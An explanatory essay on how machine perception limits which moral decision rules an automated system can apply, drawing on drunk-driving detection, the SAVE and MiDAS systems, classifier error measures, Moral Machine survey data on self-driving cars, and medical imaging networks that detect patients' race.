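# Machine Perception and the Moral Rules an AI Can Act On

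## How what a system can perceive limits the rules it can follow

Machine perception is the use of computers to learn facts about the world from cameras, microphones, other sensors and stored data. It matters to ethics because many rules about how to treat people depend on who those people are. A bar must turn away minors, for example, and an insurer might want to turn away sick people. A person following such a rule can look at the customer, ask a question or read a document. A machine can apply the rule only if it has some way to tell who is a minor or who is sick. As sensors, statistical methods and databases improve, machines can apply more of these rules. Some are discriminatory rules that used to exist only as thought experiments, like the choices in the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare.

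A decision rule ties an action to a condition that must be true before the action follows. In "if the applicant is ill, refuse", the condition is illness and the action is refusal. A rule has no effect if nobody can check its condition, though arguments about such rules usually focus on whether the action is fair. For example, a cigarette machine that accepts only coins will sell to any child with the right money, even if the owner puts a notice on it forbidding sales to under-eighteens. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant with a hundred black coats and no tickets can hand out coats, but can't follow an order to give each guest their own. Both instructions would work as written if the machine had a card reader that checked age and the cloakroom used numbered tickets.

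### Three ways to check a condition

A system's perceptual capability consists of the conditions it can sense directly, infer from something else, or look up by joining records.

Detecting drunk drivers shows the difference between sensing something and inferring it. In 2021 the US Congress ordered a safety standard under which new cars would detect an impaired driver without the driver having to do anything, and then prevent or limit driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was given the job of writing the standard, describes two main approaches in its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). One measures alcohol itself, in the driver's breath or through the skin of a finger on a touch sensor. The other uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and face, records how much the car wanders in its lane, and infers from these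 signs whether the driver has been drinking. Lane-wandering is a proxy here, a measurable feature that stands in for one the system does not measure. Proxies are often inexpensive to measure, but they can mislead, since a sober driver who is falling asleep may wander too. When the proxy is membership of a group, and each person is treated according to the group's average, economists call this statistical discrimination.

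Record linkage joins separate records that belong to the same person, without needing a sensor, so that a fact in one file becomes available to whoever holds another. The job is easy when both files carry a unique identifier, such as a birth number, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the methods, defines as an attribute that matches if and only if two records refer to the same entity. Without one, the software has to compare names, dates and addresses, and it makes mistakes.

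A camera cannot detect citizenship, but a system with access to linked records can check it in bulk. SAVE, a US government data system, originally searched immigration databases to check whether foreign-born people qualified for benefits. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), the Trump administration linked SAVE to Social Security data in May 2025, so officials can now search it using a name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. By December 2025, SAVE had processed the data of 47 million voters.

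### When a rule becomes deployable

A rule is deployable when a system can estimate its condition in time, without too much expense or intrusion, and accurately enough for whoever uses it. A system can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others. The most accurate test for a disease may be too expensive or too invasive for wide use, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) points out, which is why doctors screen with less accurate tests. Timing matters when a car's system checks for alcohol. It can keep the car from starting if it detects alcohol beforehand, but once the car is on the motorway, stopping in the lane may cause the crash the system was meant to prevent.

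The main obstacle to the drunk-driving standard has been error. NHTSA knew of no system in production that could passively measure alcohol at or above the legal limit, and it judged error rates around that limit unacceptably high. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. The agency estimated that even a 99.9% accurate system could make millions to tens of millions of errors annually, either stopping sober drivers or letting drunk ones drive. The total would be higher, about 227 million, if the system judged every trip.

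NHTSA worries about sober drivers because it has to answer for how they are treated, but other users of automated detection may not have to answer for their mistakes. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims and issued decisions without human oversight. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a lawyer who represented some of the claimants, reports that MiDAS made more than 60,000 fraud determinations over nearly two years, with an error rate of 93%. Anyone it labelled a fraud had to repay the benefits plus a 400% penalty. Many of the notices went to old addresses, and claimants who missed the 30-day limit for appeals lost the right to a hearing on the facts. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

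MiDAS was a terrible classifier by any statistical standard. The agency could still use it because the mistakes harmed about 40,000 wrongly accused people, while the agency collected the money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that some of them lost their homes or went bankrupt. The $20 million settlement came in January 2024, more than eight years after the state began to fix the system, and covered about 3,000 of the wrongly accused. So whether a technology is "too inaccurate to use" depends partly on who would use it. A careless user will tolerate many errors, and a hostile user who wants to get rid of a group of people, and doesn't much mind who else is harmed, will tolerate more.

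### Measuring the errors

Four counts describe how a classifier does: people with the feature whom it flags or misses, and people without the feature whom it flags or leaves alone. Sensitivity is the share of people with the feature whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the feature whom it leaves alone. Positive predictive value turns the matter round and gives the share of flagged people who really have the feature. It depends on both of the other measures and on prevalence, meaning how common the feature is:

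PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that out of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 (2%) have some illness and 980,000 are healthy, and that a classifier finds 90% of those who are ill. The table compares two versions of the classifier that differ only in specificity.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
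| Ill people missed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Healthy people flagged | 49,000 | 4,900 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 79% |
| All people labelled correctly | 94.9% | 99.3% |

Under the rule "if the applicant is ill, refuse", the weaker version refuses 67,000 people, nearly three in four of whom are healthy. The better version refuses 22,900, about one in five of whom is healthy. Both versions let the same 2,000 ill people through.

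An insurer could still profit from using the weaker version. Say it earns an amount *g* on each healthy customer and loses an amount *L* on each ill one. Refusing everyone the weaker version flags saves 18,000 × *L* and gives up 49,000 × *g*, so it is profitable when *L* is more than about 2.7 times *g*. The loss from a costly illness would easily exceed that. This calculation includes the harm to the 49,000 healthy people only as lost business.

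Prevalence matters as much as the classifier. If 20% of the population were ill, the weaker version would have a positive predictive value of 82%, with the same sensitivity and specificity. An employer can therefore learn very little from a hospital ward's figure about how the same software would perform on a healthy workforce. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026) reported on an examination of SAVE in which 22% of the people flagged turned out to be US citizens, which gives a positive predictive value of 78%, about that of the better classifier in the table.

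Researchers often publish a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most classifiers give each person a score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random person with the feature scores higher than a random person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 on 894 patients. They defend the measure but argue that no AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, because it reflects only the order of the scores. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced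 surgery.

### The threshold already weighs the errors

Somebody has to choose a cutoff before a system can act on a score, and moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men who had also had a biopsy. A cutoff of 0.08 caught 98% of the significant cancers but correctly cleared only 16% of the other men. With the same men and measurements, a cutoff of 0.15 caught 72% and cleared 57%.

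The best threshold for flagging a person depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the person has the feature. Let *c* be the harm of flagging someone who lacks it and 1 − *c* the harm of missing someone who has it, scaled so that the two add up to 1. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *c* from flagging and *p* × (1 − *c*) from not flagging, so flagging does less expected harm exactly when *p* is greater than *c*. The best threshold is therefore *c*, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the feature actually occurs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this known result.

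Conversely, one can infer people's values from the threshold they set. Doctors often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which means they accept up to nine women having advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman who has it for a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so they could agree on every patient's probability of malignancy and still disagree about which patients to operate on.

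Accuracy, the share of people labelled correctly, hides this because it treats both errors as equally bad, which amounts to setting *c* at one half. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. In the illness example, a classifier that calls everybody healthy finds no ill people, but it is 98% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the weaker version in the table.

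Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, applied the point to how a car's camera system identifies what is in front of it. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, building or person. The network estimates the probability of each class, and by default the software picks the most likely one for each pixel. This default implicitly gives every error the same cost, so mistaking a person for road is treated as no worse than mistaking a building for a tree. The researchers used the same trained network and street images throughout and changed only the costs. "Altruistic" costs heavily penalized overlooking other people in traffic, while "egoistic" costs put the passenger's safety and comfort first.

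| Costs | Person pixels found (sensitivity) | "Person" labels that were right (positive predictive value) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (the default) | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

These figures are for the street area of the image, but on the pavement the egoistic setting found only 54.8% of person pixels. The network mostly missed parts of people who stood behind cars or around corners, so the street figures do not mean that it missed three pedestrians in ten entirely. Chan and colleagues picked their cost values ad hoc and wanted only to show that such values matter, which they do convincingly. An engineer who keeps the default has still set how much overlooking a person counts, probably without noticing. Perceiving and deciding are also less separate than the words suggest, because a judgement about how bad each kind of error is has gone into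 the label "person" before any rule about persons applies.

### Possible, lawful, right

Whether a system can follow a decision rule, whether the law allows it, and whether it is right are separate questions. A statute requires cars that stop drunk drivers, an aim few people would dispute, but no car on sale can do this. Officials can and do run voter rolls through SAVE. A lower court found that the system violated federal privacy protections, but the Supreme Court is allowing its use, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Neither the match rate nor a court order settles whether it is right to make citizens prove their status because of a bad match. Opponents of a rule have a practical reason to keep these questions separate, because the objection that it doesn't work no longer holds when the sensor improves.

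Moral philosophers have asked whether a principle nobody can apply could still be correct, and many have held that it could not. Holly Smith's *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* sets out to define what makes a principle usable, with examples such as a diner who cannot be sure that the jacket he is about to put on is his own. On her account, a person can use a principle in the narrow sense if her beliefs let her derive from it a particular act that she thinks she can perform, and in the broad sense if those beliefs are also true. A husband who follows the rule "give your wife a card if and only if today is your anniversary" but has the date wrong by a week uses the rule only in the narrow sense. Someone who knows that she must carry out her job responsibilities but has no idea what they are cannot use that principle in either sense.

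Under Smith's definition, a person who thinks an act is merely likely to meet a principle's requirement cannot use that principle. She can, however, use a different principle that tells her to do whatever is highly likely to meet that requirement. Smith later preferred to keep the original principle as the standard of right and wrong and add ranked fallback guides for people who lack information, such as "do what is most likely to be right". In *Moral Decision Guides*, Smith (2022) argues that these fallbacks are part of morality, not just general advice on acting rationally.

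Graham (2019), in a review of Smith's book *Making Morality Work*, objects that its standard for using a moral principle is too strict. Suppose a button has a 50% chance of doing good and otherwise does nothing. Graham argues that someone who presses it because she believes in maximising utility has surely used that principle, however unsure she is of the outcome. He would keep the principle and attribute the difficulty to the limits of the people applying it. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, goes further and argues that no moral theory is usable by everyone, even by people who know all the moral facts.

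The useful part of this dispute for machines is the replacement of one principle with another, because a classifier always requires it. An insurer may intend to refuse only the ill, but its software refuses anyone whose score passes the cutoff. When the weaker classifier turns away 49,000 healthy people, it follows the cutoff rule without error, but each refusal breaks the rule the insurer intended.

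## Self-driving cars and the choice of whom to spare

The Moral Machine website asked members of the public whom a self-driving car should kill in a crash it could not avoid. Every scenario assumed that the car could identify with certainty who was a child, a doctor or a criminal. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede in *The Moral Machine experiment* that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, and explain that they needed it to keep the project tractable. Most of the debate since then has been about whether the public's answers should count. A carmaker that wanted to follow those answers would also need a car that can tell these people apart.

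### How the survey turned clicks into preferences

The site opened in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each session presented thirteen dilemmas, and for each one the visitor saw drawings of two possible outcomes and clicked on one. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. It will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, unless it swerves and kills the man, woman and boy inside it.

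Twelve of the thirteen dilemmas tested the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, number, and species (people or pets), with two dilemmas for each feature. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With one to five characters on each side, there were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

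The researchers worked out the weight of each feature by conjoint analysis, a method for finding how much single features count when people choose between whole bundles of them. For age, they computed how often visitors spared young characters and how often they spared elderly ones, across all the combinations of other features, and subtracted one from the other:

effect of age = P(spared, given young) − P(spared, given elderly) = 0.49

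Because the software mixed the other features at random, they favour each side about equally often and drop out of the difference. In an age dilemma the visitor spares one side and kills the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the young about three times in four. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the effects for all nine features:

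| Visitors tended to spare | Rather than | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pets | 0.58 |
| More lives | Fewer lives | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| Higher social status | Lower social status | 0.35 |
| The fit | The less fit | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever was safe if the car stayed on course | Whoever was safe if it swerved | 0.06 |

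By the same arithmetic, visitors spared the higher-status characters about two times in three, but spared women only 56 times in 100.

The visitors were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and visitors from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the site, later wrote that the team had included status and fitness partly to show why nobody should follow the results blindly.

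### The German rule

Germany had already rejected several of these preferences before the results came out. At the transport minister's request, its ethics commission on automated driving drew up rules for such cars in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under Rule 9, as the Australian transport research body iMOVE summarises it, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who sat on the commission, defended the rule in the TUM interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked about a car that must hit either a child or an older person, he answered that human dignity is inviolable, so cars should not decide by a person's characteristics.

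The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. In 2021, a German law made the ban on considering personal characteristics binding. It requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first. If the car can't avoid endangering someone's life, the system must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

Rule 9 is a use restriction. It forbids a car to act on a feature that it may well be able to perceive. A carmaker could install an excellent age classifier and still comply, as long as the car didn't use it to choose whom to hit. Awad and colleagues accept that governments may decide against special treatment for children, but they predict a strong backlash when an autonomous vehicle sacrifices children.

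### When people may choose equality

The Moral Machine website gave visitors no option to treat people equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this was why visitors' answers showed a preference for inequality. They distinguished personal features, or facts about who someone is, from structural features, or facts about the situation, such as how many people are at risk, and then ran three studies.

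The first study had 2,352 participants from the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative of each country. One group of 1,129 had to choose, for instance, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% would save the women, but 97.9% of the second group preferred equal treatment. The change was smaller for age. In the first group, 96.1% would save children over the elderly, compared with 22.2% of the second group, where 77.3% chose equality.

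The 87.7% and the Moral Machine's effect of 0.12 for sex measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. When a survey question mentions only sex, even a faint preference can decide the answer. In the Moral Machine, everything else in the picture could outweigh the same preference.

In the first study, the option of equal treatment was the only one that did not mention killing, and people may have chosen it for that reason. The second study, with 843 Americans, fixed this by describing a car that decides whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person is a man or a woman. Large majorities still wanted the car to disregard sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), and 61.1% wanted it to disregard age. Obeying the law was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who did. In the third study, 993 Americans chose which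 of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% picked the one that considered only structural features.

Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between killing a black person and a white person. The totals might have revealed racial bias, but few would conclude that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues defended their findings. They pointed out that an equally accurate description of the equal option would be a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. The more neutral wording of the second study had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also published data that the original paper had left out. After making their thirteen choices, some visitors had seen a page with a slider for each of the nine features,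 and could set a slider to the middle to show that the feature should not matter. More than 99% of those visitors moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers data on 585,531 people.

The slider settings matched the strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally. For sex, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, the most common setting was equality, in line with the weak effects in the table. The results differed only for status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to treat everyone the same.

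Each slider started from an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people disliked contradicting themselves. That is a fair worry, but the same visitors contradicted themselves about status, so their consistency about age probably reflects what many of them believed.

In the second study of the 2020 paper, 81.6% of participants preferred to save more lives, and 17.9% preferred to treat larger and smaller groups equally. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, noticed that the paper's supplement seems to give these figures the other way round from earlier citations, and asked for a correction. Paulo and colleagues explain in a note that the supplement reversed the two numbers by mistake, and that Bigman confirmed this to them. A majority in the first study also preferred to save more lives (60.0%, against 39.7% for equality).

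### Equal treatment still needs a rule

A rule to treat potential victims equally does not determine which way a car should steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) prefer the word "impartiality", which only excludes certain reasons from a decision. An impartial car needs a further rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. They presented 102 people with each of these three rules in dilemmas about sex, status and age. Participants chose staying on course most often (76.1% of the time), followed by random choice (67.0%) and alternation (61.1%).

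The next table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. The middle columns come from the 2020 studies, and the status figure in the forced-choice column is the one Hölzer reports.

| Feature | Forced to choose | Could tell the car to disregard the feature | Could choose a specific impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 87.7% save women | 92.6% disregard | 89.5% impartial |
| Status | 79.7% save higher status | 84.7% disregard | 73.5% impartial |
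| Age | 96.1% save children | 61.1% disregard | 41.2% impartial |

The 2025 sample was small and the wording differed from that of the earlier studies, but support for impartiality about sex hardly changes. Support for impartiality about age falls from 77.3% in the first study of 2020 to 41.2% once people see what an impartial car would do. Most people seem not to want cars that rank men against women or doctors against the homeless. Their answers about children depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

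The impartial rules also differ in how much a car must perceive to follow them. Staying on course requires no facts about the people. Random choice requires the car to detect a person on each side. Saving the larger group requires it to count people, some of whom may be standing behind others, and Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always do this accurately. Only alternation between killing men and killing women requires a fleet to identify the sex of every victim. It therefore needs the same classifier as a rule that always favours women, though people may see alternation as impartial.

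### Ignoring a feature or failing to detect it

Bigman and Gray note in passing that it may be hard to program a deep sense of equality into a car, but that the car can in practice value lives equally by "ignoring (or failing to detect)" gender, age and social class. They add that ignoring personal features is also more consistent with what cars can currently do. For machines, this remark matters more than the percentages they report.

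Suppose one self-driving car estimates the ages of a child and a pensioner but disregards them, while another cannot tell the two apart. Both steer the same way, so a bystander could not tell which car was which. Adding a rule to "spare the young" would take only a small change to the first car's software, because it already estimates age. For the second car, an engineer would have to gather labelled images, train an age classifier and test it. It is also harder to check that the first car ignores age, since an inspector has to establish that the age estimate never affects the steering.

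A car that has no category for age can still treat people of different ages differently. It responds to size and movement, and children are smaller than adults and move in more varied ways, so the car could detect adults but miss children.

### A policy for every car

The Moral Machine presents each crash as a single decision, and in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Abby Everett Jaques says she thinks this guarantees wrong answers. An algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy", she writes, so we have to ask what kind of world it would create if every car followed it. Her example is a supermarket car park full of cars that spare children at the expense of the elderly. Children dart about without fear, while the cars veer around them and into older shoppers, who are "almost certain to be run over". Older people would lose access to public places, which nobody intended when they chose to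 save one child in one crash.

The example exaggerates the danger, because the preference would matter only when a car can no longer stop, and a car moving at parking speed nearly always can. Older shoppers would run a somewhat higher risk, probably a small one. Her argument doesn't depend on there being many deaths, though. Unlike a driver who swerves towards a pensioner once in a panic, a carmaker that programs the same choice deliberately gives every old person a slightly higher chance of dying wherever the cars drive.

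Jaques tests other rules in the same way. If cars swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians have a reason to walk in the road. If cars give less protection to people who cross illegally, the policy amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. She would rather redesign streets with guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines, and perhaps leave the remaining cases to chance. Her objection to the jaywalking rule is good, but she disagrees with the 53.1% who wanted to spare the law-abiding even when they could choose to treat everyone equally.

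The philosopher John Harris went further and called the whole project useless. He compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers can be wrong just as majorities can, and that philosophers' judgements about such cases also change with the order and wording of the questions. They would let public preferences inform the law without deciding it, which seems reasonable as long as the surveys include an option like the one Bigman and Gray added.

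Jaques also argues that nobody can see a person's social value, because some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear Savile Row suits. Even a correct label would be a poor guide to a person's effect on the world, since a kind young doctor might save the life of a future dictator. Better cameras would not make a rule based on status workable, because status is not visible. Age and sex are different, because people usually judge them correctly by eye.

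### What a car can tell about a pedestrian

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg, states that current systems cannot reliably detect age, social status or gender. He gives no error rates and does not say how accurate a system would have to be to count as reliable. Computer-vision researchers, however, publish scores that seem high for recognising two of these three traits.

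Pedestrian attribute recognition software takes a picture of a person and labels features such as sex, age group, clothing and bags. In *VLM-PAR*, Sellam, Bekhouche and colleagues (December 2025) described a system built on SigLIP 2, a model already trained to match pictures with text. They left that model unchanged and gave it a text question about each attribute. For each attribute, they also trained a small additional network that uses the question to pick out the relevant visual details. The system reached a mean accuracy of 92.9% on PA-100K, a set of 100,000 surveillance images, 93.5% on PETA, whose labels include gender and age group, and 85.4% on Market-1501.

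Mean accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity across all attributes. A score of 93% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on any one attribute, and rare attributes cause the same problem as the rare illness did earlier. If 7% of pedestrians were children, and a system correctly identified 93% of the children and 93% of the adults, half of the pedestrians it labeled as children would be adults.

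Results for children are worse than the averages suggest. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), "under 16" was among the ten attributes that a standard system recognised worst in each of three related sets of images. The paper measures performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and falls sharply if either is low. The score for under-16s was 75.8 on the first set, 70.1 on the second and 59.0 on the third, which showed nobody the system had seen during training. A system would get a score of 59.0 if it found 59% of the under-16s and was wrong about 41% of the people it labelled as under 16.

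Adding artificial pictures of young people to the training data raised the first two scores by about three points at best. It never improved the score on unfamiliar people, which is the one that matters on a street.

Fitness and status are no easier to recognize. Body fat was also among the ten weakest attributes in one of the sets. The closest attribute to status was wearing a suit, and its F1 scores were only 66 to 69. A suit is also a poor proxy for status if Jaques is right about Savile Row.

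Even these scores may not carry over from surveillance cameras to cars. Sellam and colleagues list poor performance in new settings among the main weaknesses of existing systems. Each benchmark image is already cropped around a person, and two of the three sets that Alonso and colleagues describe were recorded with indoor cameras. A car has to find the person first, who may be half hidden behind a van, at night or in rain. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second, and to apply a rule about whom to hit, it must classify the people ahead while it can still steer. However, a car approaching a pedestrian captures many successive images of the same person, often with more than one kind of sensor, and could combine them into a better estimate than any single image allows.

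Hölzer's statement therefore holds for any carmaker that would have to answer for its mistakes. The benchmarks suggest that it could become out of date for two of the three features, sex and age. A careless manufacturer could already try to make its cars spare the young, but the cars would count many adults as children and miss many children.

### Braking, and who gets missed

Existing rules give carmakers little reason to build cars that choose whom to spare. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping allows a car to swerve away from an imminent collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the people inside and for other road users. Swerving must not cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane into braking that its driver cannot manage. A car that only brakes needs no information about anyone's age, sex or status,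 and Hölzer argues that braking should be the default until cars can estimate the further risks of swerving, such as rolling over or hitting somebody they have not detected.

A self-driving car does have to detect that somebody is there, and detectors have missed some groups of people more often than others. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, took a standard set of street pictures and labelled each of the 589 pedestrians in its test images as male or female and as child or adult. He compared how often 33 published detectors missed each group. All 24 of the best detectors missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Most detectors also missed women more often than men, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

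Those results are now dated, and they had limits at the time. Only 7% of the labelled pedestrians, about forty, were children. The pictures did not come from cars, one person did all the labelling, and the test used single images without lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars carry. But the likely causes remain. Brandão suggested that the training pictures contained too few children, and that children are harder to detect because they are small and often run or bend down. In 2025, Hölzer still lists small size and unbalanced data as sources of unequal treatment. He writes that engineers can reduce the effect of size but cannot remove it.

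The fairest detector is not always the safest. Brandão's best detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still found more children than the next-best detector did. A carmaker that insisted on a smaller gap could have produced cars that hit more children. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) suggests using public opinion to determine what a driving system perceives. This would give the public a say in a choice that the earlier study of altruistic and egoistic costs had left to the researchers.

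Correcting this kind of inequality requires information about age. Engineers cannot find out that a detector misses children unless somebody has labelled the children in the test images, and they may need the same labels in the training data to improve detection. But a manufacturer could test its detector separately on children and adults, correct the difference in detection, and still sell a car that classifies both only as "person". That car would protect children better than one whose makers had refused to consider age.

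A manufacturer might also want the car itself to recognise children, so that it can slow down early when one is near the kerb. Slowing for a short adult delays the car by a few seconds, while failing to slow for a child may kill the child, so the best threshold for labelling someone a child is low. A classifier could be useful for this even if half the people it labels as children are adults, but it would be a terrible basis for choosing whom to hit. The German ban would allow the car to slow for children, because it applies only when the car will endanger somebody's life whatever it does. But the car's software would then contain an age estimate, and only the ban would prevent the manufacturer from using it in a crash.

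## Medical scans that reveal race and insurance status

Developers of medical software can create an age classifier by accident, unlike a carmaker that knowingly adds one to its cars. When they train a neural network only to find disease in X-rays, the network may also learn to detect signs of a patient's age, sex or race, and its diagnoses may depend on them. The effect can be the same as if somebody had written a discriminatory rule, such as "if the patient is Black, require stronger evidence of disease".

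### How shortcuts form

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the diagnoses in a set of example images, and the network can use any feature that improves the match. Suppose most of the heart-failure patients in the examples are old and most of the others are young. Signs of age, such as thinner bones, help predict the diagnosis and may be easier to detect than signs of a failing heart. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a network's reliance on a feature that accompanies the disease in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Such a network can do well on patients from the same source as the training data and badly on others. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* gives the example of COVID-19 models that learned which institution an image came from.

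In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained networks to rely on shortcuts. In one experiment, all the training patients with heart failure were of one sex and all those without it were of the other. On test patients whose sex was unrelated to their diagnosis, the network had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on balanced data. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pneumonia in two large public collections of X-rays, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other. Real training data are rarely so lopsided, so these results are close to worst cases.

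### Race in X-rays, ultrasound and vital signs

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used nine collections of scans, and the three largest, all of chest X-rays, covered about 209,000 patients. The table shows the AUROC for recognising Black patients.

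| Type of scan | New patients from the same collection | Patients from a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| X-ray of the neck | 0.92 | not tested |
| X-ray of the hand | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race from X-rays with no sign of disease (0.94), and after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density (0.96 and 0.94). They also performed well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution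 of diseases reached only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the score may have dropped because balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

The network recognised race surprisingly well even in degraded images. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and some signal remained at 4 by 4. Adding noise reduced the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, the network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. It still recognised race when the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, leaving pictures that the radiologists among them could no longer identify as X-rays. Developers therefore can't make software blind to race by cropping or blurring the scans.

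Gichoya and colleagues could not say which features revealed race, and later researchers have found several candidates. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), which reviews this work, counting the pixels of each shade of grey is enough to identify race, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken is another major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) took X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients and used a system to describe in words how the two groups differed. The paper attributed the network's success largely to causes other than biology.

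The evidence for such causes is strongest in ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The networks predicted sex well (0.85) and age to within about nine years, but predicted race poorly (0.63 to 0.71). The researchers then changed the mix of patients in the training data. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. The more closely race was correlated with sex or age, the better the networks seemed to predict race, with results from 0.53 to 0.85. At the top of that range, the networks were in effect predicting sex or age, which matched race because of the mix of patients in the data.

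This probably doesn't explain most of the X-ray results, because age, sex, disease and build together predicted race much less well than the X-rays did. But it shows that a high AUROC for race is not evidence that races differ biologically. And a network that has really learned to detect sex would fail to predict race in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

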